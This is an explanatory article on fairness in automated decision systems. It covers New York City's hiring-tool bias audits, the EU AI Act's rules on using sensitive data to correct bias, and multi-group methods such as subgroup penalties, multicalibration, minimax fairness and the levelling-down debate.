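The audit also omits people whose sex or ethnicity is unknown (250 in this example), although it must include a count of them. The companies Holistic AI and retrain.ai raised the problem of small samples in comments on the draft rules, which appear on *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), a page by DCWP, the city department that enforces the law.

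Such an audit can reveal an intersectional gap but not displacement, because the rules don't require a comparison with an earlier version of the tool. It can also combine data from several employers, which may hide differences between jobs. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role.

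New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) puts little pressure on employers to fix what an audit finds. Under city guidance, they need not act on the result, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, though a tool with unequal effects could still expose them to a claim under state discrimination law. The law sets fines of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. In December 2025 the State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). The city has since ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, in *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026).

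The European Union has focused on a different obstacle, access to data. Its data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion and health. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed such data to detect and correct bias. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that paragraph with Article 4a.

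Article 4a keeps the exception and extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems. All of them may use special categories of data only where strictly necessary, which the EU's data protection bodies had recommended in January 2026, according to the National Law Review. They must also meet these conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough;
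- technical measures limit re-use and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes;
- only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access;
- no other party receives or gains access to the data;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- its records explain why it needed the data.

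Two of these conditions can make displacement harder to detect. The ban on access by others makes it hard to hand individual records to an outside auditor, although the auditor could send code and receive totals, as the journalists did in Amsterdam. Under the deletion rule, a team that treats the bias as corrected once the targeted gap closes might delete the data before checking the other gaps. The team should fill in the whole table first and keep the totals.

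Sex, age and parenthood are not special categories of personal data, so ordinary data protection rules apply to them. A European team can therefore often check for disparities across these attributes without relying on Article 4a.

Article 4a gives permission, but it doesn't require anyone it newly covers to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to do so once the main requirements for those systems apply. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the permission applies from 2 February 2025, and the main requirements apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The regulation doesn't list the groups to examine. It refers to biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. These could involve more attributes than New York's audits cover,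 but the provider chooses which to examine.

If an organisation has no record of an attribute, it can ask people to volunteer the information, or it can estimate it, as Meta does with race. Volunteers may differ from everyone else, and estimates usually make gaps look smaller. Suppose 80% of the people estimated to be in group A belong to A, and so do 10% of those estimated to be in group B. If the errors are unrelated to how the system treats people, a true gap of 10 points will appear as 7. A team that uses estimates should set a stricter limit in its stopping rule to allow for this.

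## Can a system be made fair to every group at once?

If tests show that a correction harms a group it did not target, developers can try to correct for several groups at once. No method can protect every conceivable group, so existing methods protect either a list of groups or every group that a certain kind of rule can describe.

### Penalties for several gaps

A developer can train a model to minimise its error plus a penalty for each gap that matters:

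error + λ₁ × gap by sex + λ₂ × gap by origin + …

Each λ sets how much extra error the developer will accept to narrow the corresponding gap. Even when the gap on each separate attribute is small, subgroups defined by combinations of attributes can still fare unequally, so several recent methods also cover those combinations.

*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* compares the two approaches on data about reoffending. With a penalty for differences between two ethnic categories, the average predicted rate still varied between subgroups defined by sex and ethnicity. With a penalty that covered all the protected attributes, the rates were similar in every subgroup. But if actual reoffending rates differ between subgroups, a model that predicts the same average rate for all of them must overestimate or underestimate the rate for some of them.

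*APFEx* (2025) sets a separate constraint for each combination of groups, such as Black women, and searches for the best compromises between accuracy and fairness. *MIFair* (2026) penalises mutual information, a measure of how much a person's group reveals about the model's output. It also notes that existing fairness tools rarely support subgroups in practice.

Making a system fair to more groups usually makes it less accurate. In the earlier college example, giving all four subgroups the same admission rate meant losing nearly three times as many test-score points as equalising the rates for men and women.

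### A game between a learner and an auditor

The number of subgroups doubles with each yes-or-no attribute, from four with two attributes to more than a million with 20, so a developer can't write a penalty for each one. The method in Kearns and colleagues' gerrymandering paper adds penalties only for subgroups that turn out to be badly treated. It treats training as a game between two programs, a learner and an auditor:

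1. The learner trains a model to minimise error plus penalties for unfairness to the subgroups found so far.
2. The auditor searches for the subgroup that the learner's models, taken together, treat most unfairly.
3. The learner adds a penalty for that subgroup and trains again.

The final system chooses at random among the models from all the rounds. If both programs always found the best answer, the game would converge on the most accurate system that keeps every subgroup's unfairness below a chosen limit. Unfairness is again a subgroup's size multiplied by its gap in false positive rates. In practice, both programs approximate the best answer with linear regression, so the auditor may miss a subgroup.

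Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, tested the method on four datasets. One task was to predict which of 1,994 American communities had high rates of violent crime. There, the method cut the worst subgroup unfairness from 0.026 to below 0.005 but raised the error rate from 12% to 16%. For a subgroup containing a tenth of the communities, this is like reducing a 26-point gap to less than 5 points. These results come from the training data, so performance on new communities could be worse.

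They also checked the auditor with an exhaustive search of subgroups defined by the proportions of white and Black residents. The first model wrongly flagged mostly white communities too often. By round 7, the bias had reversed and fell on mostly Black communities, so stopping there would not have removed it. By round 13, it had reversed again. The swings then became smaller, and by round 1,301 no subgroup's unfairness was above 0.0028. On a sample of census data, the game had not settled after about 180,000 rounds.

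The researchers compared this method with a simpler one that equalised false positive rates for each attribute separately. The simpler method left much more subgroup unfairness on three of the four datasets, and did almost as well on the fourth, which covered law students. It still reduced subgroup unfairness on all but one dataset, though by less than the first method did.

### Multicalibration

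A score is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people with a predicted risk of 20% have the predicted outcome. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, extend this requirement to many overlapping groups. Their condition, multicalibration, requires that for every group S in a chosen collection and every predicted value v:

|average true probability among members of S with prediction v − v| ≤ α

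α is the tolerance, and the definition also allows exceptions for up to a fraction α of each group. The collection could include, for example, every group defined by a combination of four attributes.

The algorithm looks for a group in which the members given a particular prediction have an actual rate that differs from it. If the difference exceeds the tolerance, the algorithm corrects those members' predictions by that amount, then searches again until no such differences remain.

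Suppose a hospital predicts a 20% risk of readmission for each of 1,000 patients, and 200 of them return. The scores are right on average. But the patients include 200 older foreign-born women, of whom 70 return, so the algorithm raises these women's scores to 35%. Only 130 of the other 800 patients (16.25%) return, so the next update lowers their scores from 20% to 16.25%.

Both updates make the predictions more accurate. If an update adds exactly the right amount δ to the scores of a proportion s of patients, the mean squared error falls by s × δ². The update for the women lowers it by 0.2 × 0.15², or 0.0045. The error can't fall below zero, so the process must end. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that a multicalibrated predictor can come within 6α of the mean squared error of the best predictor in any chosen comparison set.

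Correcting one group's scores therefore doesn't require less accurate scores for anyone else, but it can still change how many places each group gets in a programme. If the hospital offers follow-up to the 200 patients with the highest scores, the older foreign-born women now get every place. Before the update, all 1,000 patients had the same score, so a random draw would have given about 160 of the places to the other patients.

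Multicalibration doesn't equalise false positive rates when base rates differ. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this with the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is more common among Ashkenazi Jews. An accurate prediction may produce more false positives in that group, but lowering the group's scores to equalise the rates would hide a real risk. They also accept that their method can't correct unfair data, such as records of biased decisions by caseworkers.

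*Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) shows how to turn multicalibrated scores into decisions that satisfy fairness constraints for overlapping groups. A developer can therefore make the scores accurate first and deal with unequal decisions afterwards.

The largest reported use of multicalibration is at Meta. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that needs a list of protected attributes but not a list of groups. It trains decision trees on the attributes and the original prediction to find where that prediction is wrong. On 11 public datasets, it reduced a measure of multicalibration error by 56.1% on average, compared with 1.4% for the original algorithm.

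That comparison disadvantages the original algorithm because it covered a huge number of groups that the algorithm was not set up to protect. For those it was set up to protect, fewer than 15 per dataset, the original algorithm reduced the error by 36% and MCGrad by 54%. Meta has since used MCGrad in hundreds of models, and it outperformed the company's existing calibration method in 24 of 27 live tests. But Tax and colleagues report overall predictive performance for these tests, not results for each group.

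A separate correction step isn't always worthwhile. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites research by Hansen and colleagues in which ordinary calibration sometimes produced better multicalibration than setting aside data for that step. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) found that correction generally helped, although some models already had little error to remove.

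### The worst-off group

Another approach, often called minimax fairness, is to choose the model whose highest group error is as low as possible. A developer can do this by retraining the model repeatedly, each time giving more weight to records from the group with the highest error. The table gives invented error rates for four models and four groups of equal size.

| Model | Younger men | Older men | Younger women | Older women | Average | Largest gap |
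|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8% | 12% | 10% | 22% | 13% | 14 points |
| Equal errors | 22% | 22% | 22% | 22% | 22% | 0 |
| Lowest worst error | 12% | 15% | 14% | 16% | 14.25% | 4 points |
| No group worse off | 8% | 12% | 10% | 19% | 12.25% | 11 points |

The minimax choice is the third model, which lowers the error for older women from 22% to 16%. The method guarantees only that no available model has a lower error for its worst-off group, and here every other group does worse than under the original model. If one group's outcomes are hard to predict, the method may make predictions much less accurate for other groups while barely improving them for that one.

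Better data can help the worst-off group without that sacrifice. In *Measuring and Mitigating Allocation Unfairness Across the Machine Learning Pipeline*, Maheshwari (2024) created synthetic records for small subgroups by combining and transforming records from the larger groups that contain them. This improved performance in worst-case scenarios. The method relies on the subgroup resembling the larger groups. Synthetic data is also not always safe, as the side effects of Fair-SMOTE showed.

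### Small groups

Ten yes-or-no attributes divide 10,000 people into 1,024 subgroups with fewer than ten people each, on average. In the theory of multicalibration, the number of labelled records needed depends more on the size of the groups than on how many there are. Under Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' bound, doubling the number of groups to 2,048 raises the number of records needed by about 10%. Halving the size of the smallest protected group nearly triples it, and halving the tolerance α multiplies it by about 45.

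Kearns and colleagues weight each gap by the size of the group, which reduces the need for data but gives very small groups little protection. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* recommends calculating the smallest gap that a test could detect in a subgroup of each size. A developer could then distinguish a group with no visible problem from one too small to test.

It can even be uncertain which group is worst off. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, trained models on US census data and compared subgroups defined by race and sex. As a baseline, Tomar compared pairs of uncorrected models that differed only in their random seed, which also changed the sample of records. The subgroup with the lowest accuracy differed between the two models in 58.4% of pairs. A minimax method could therefore give up accuracy to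 help a group that only appears to be worst off.

### Levelling down

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell object that many fairness methods achieve equality by making people worse off. The "equal errors" model in the table is an extreme case. It closes every gap by raising the other groups' error rates to the 22% that older women already had. With 1,000 people in each group, it makes 360 more errors than the original model and prevents none for older women, the group it was supposed to help. In a medical test, the additional errors could include missed cancers.

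*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces this objection to philosophers such as Derek Parfit, who discussed whether equality is worth having if it benefits nobody. One reply is that relative position sometimes matters. If two groups compete for the same jobs, removing one group's unfair advantage helps the other. That reply doesn't apply to a medical test, because a patient gains nothing from another patient's misdiagnosis.

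Tomar found levelling down in a method that sets separate cut-offs to equalise true and false positive rates between groups. The method lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points for the whole population and for the worst-off subgroup. Accuracy can exaggerate the damage, because a model can score well on it by matching the base rate. A measure that gives equal weight to people with and without the outcome showed smaller losses, of 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 for the worst-off subgroup.

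In 94.2% of the cases where the method narrowed a gap by race or sex, either the gap between subgroups widened or predictions for the worst-off subgroup became less accurate. Changing only the random seed produced the same pattern in 55.0% of apparent improvements. Tomar found no sign, beyond chance, that these losses were concentrated in particular subgroups, although the results could easily be mistaken for displacement. The losses probably occur because new cut-offs equalise error rates by making predictions worse for other groups, without making them more informative for the group the model predicts least well.

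Most of these models would also fail an ordinary accuracy check. Only 1.7% of the improvements kept accuracy within one point of the original model's.

### Helping one group without harming another

A developer can rule out levelling down by requiring that no group be worse off than it was without the correction. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* proposes combining this requirement with equality between groups. If equality is impossible without harming someone, the developer must accept a smaller improvement. For advertising, Imana and colleagues cite simulations in which corrections risked levelling down unless a constraint prevented the total number of ads shown from falling. They recommend that future regulation explicitly address this risk.

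In their zero-sum study, Chen and colleagues tested a simple version of a floor. They applied MirrorFair, their strongest method, only to the disadvantaged group and kept the original decisions for everyone else. Compared with the full method, this raised the advantaged group's selection rate in 19 of 32 tasks and left the disadvantaged group's rate about the same in 31. But the gap between the groups' rates was larger in 16 tasks and smaller in only one.

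The floor also requires more places, so a college with a fixed number of places can't protect every group this way. The overall selection rate rose by 3.3 percentage points with the floor, compared with 2.3 under the full method. In tasks with two protected attributes, it rose by 8.1 points, compared with 6.4.

Sometimes a developer can avoid the trade-off by finding a different model that is just as accurate and has smaller gaps between groups. US employment law gives employers a reason to look for one, because a selection method with unequal effects can be unlawful if the employer refuses a less discriminatory alternative that meets its needs. The last model in the table would be such an alternative, since it makes fewer errors for older women and no more for anyone else.

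There is some evidence that such models exist. In all four datasets in the 2018 study by Kearns and colleagues, a developer could considerably reduce the most accurate model's unfairness on single attributes with little or no increase in error. Developers should compare every group's results while searching for a model and retest the one they choose on new cases.

### When some displacement remains

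Once a developer has found the best available models, helping one group may require harming another. People then disagree about whose losses should count most.

One view is that groups with a history of disadvantage should get priority. Past discrimination can affect the facts a model uses, such as income, so treating groups equally now may preserve the effects of that discrimination. A small loss for a group that has long had better opportunities may be acceptable if it reduces that inequality. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that preferential treatment may be justified in such cases, and describe earlier work by Hardt and colleagues as promoting equal error rates as a form of "corrective discrimination". India's reserved seats for women follow the same principle.

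This view is harder to apply when attributes overlap. Under the college's Plan A, foreign-born men lose places to native-born women. Each group is disadvantaged on one attribute and advantaged on the other, so someone has to decide which disadvantage matters more. The same question arises for the castes that lost seats to Delhi's quota for women.

Others would limit the harm to any group, whatever its history. A needless fraud investigation is frightening for anyone, and a rule that protects everyone also covers small groups whose disadvantage nobody has recognised. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose minimum standards of performance for every group, and Kearns and colleagues apply their limit to all subgroups in the same way. Such rules may also meet less political resistance, since Chen and colleagues cite research suggesting that even people with strong egalitarian values may resist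 a policy if they think one group's gain is another's loss.

If this view defines "harm" as falling below the current level, it protects advantages that a group may have gained unfairly. When the number of places is fixed, a strict version would forbid any correction, including the extra points for blood type O in the lung score. A minimum standard avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what each group had before, but someone still has to choose the standard.

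A third view is that some of these systems should not exist. Amnesty International takes this view of risk profiling, and Amsterdam's Participation Council held the same view of Smart Check. The best argument for it is that fairness between groups doesn't justify what a system does to them. A model could wrongly flag 10% of every subgroup and still subject thousands of innocent people to investigation. Multi-group methods also leave the developer's choice of what to predict unchanged, and the unfairness may begin there.

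The case for not building a system is strongest when an institution can do without one, for example by simplifying benefit rules or checking applications at random. The case is weaker when the alternative is a biased human process that nobody measures, as it may have been in Amsterdam. The argument doesn't help with allocating donor organs, because there are too few for everyone who needs one and any way of choosing between patients will favour some groups over others.
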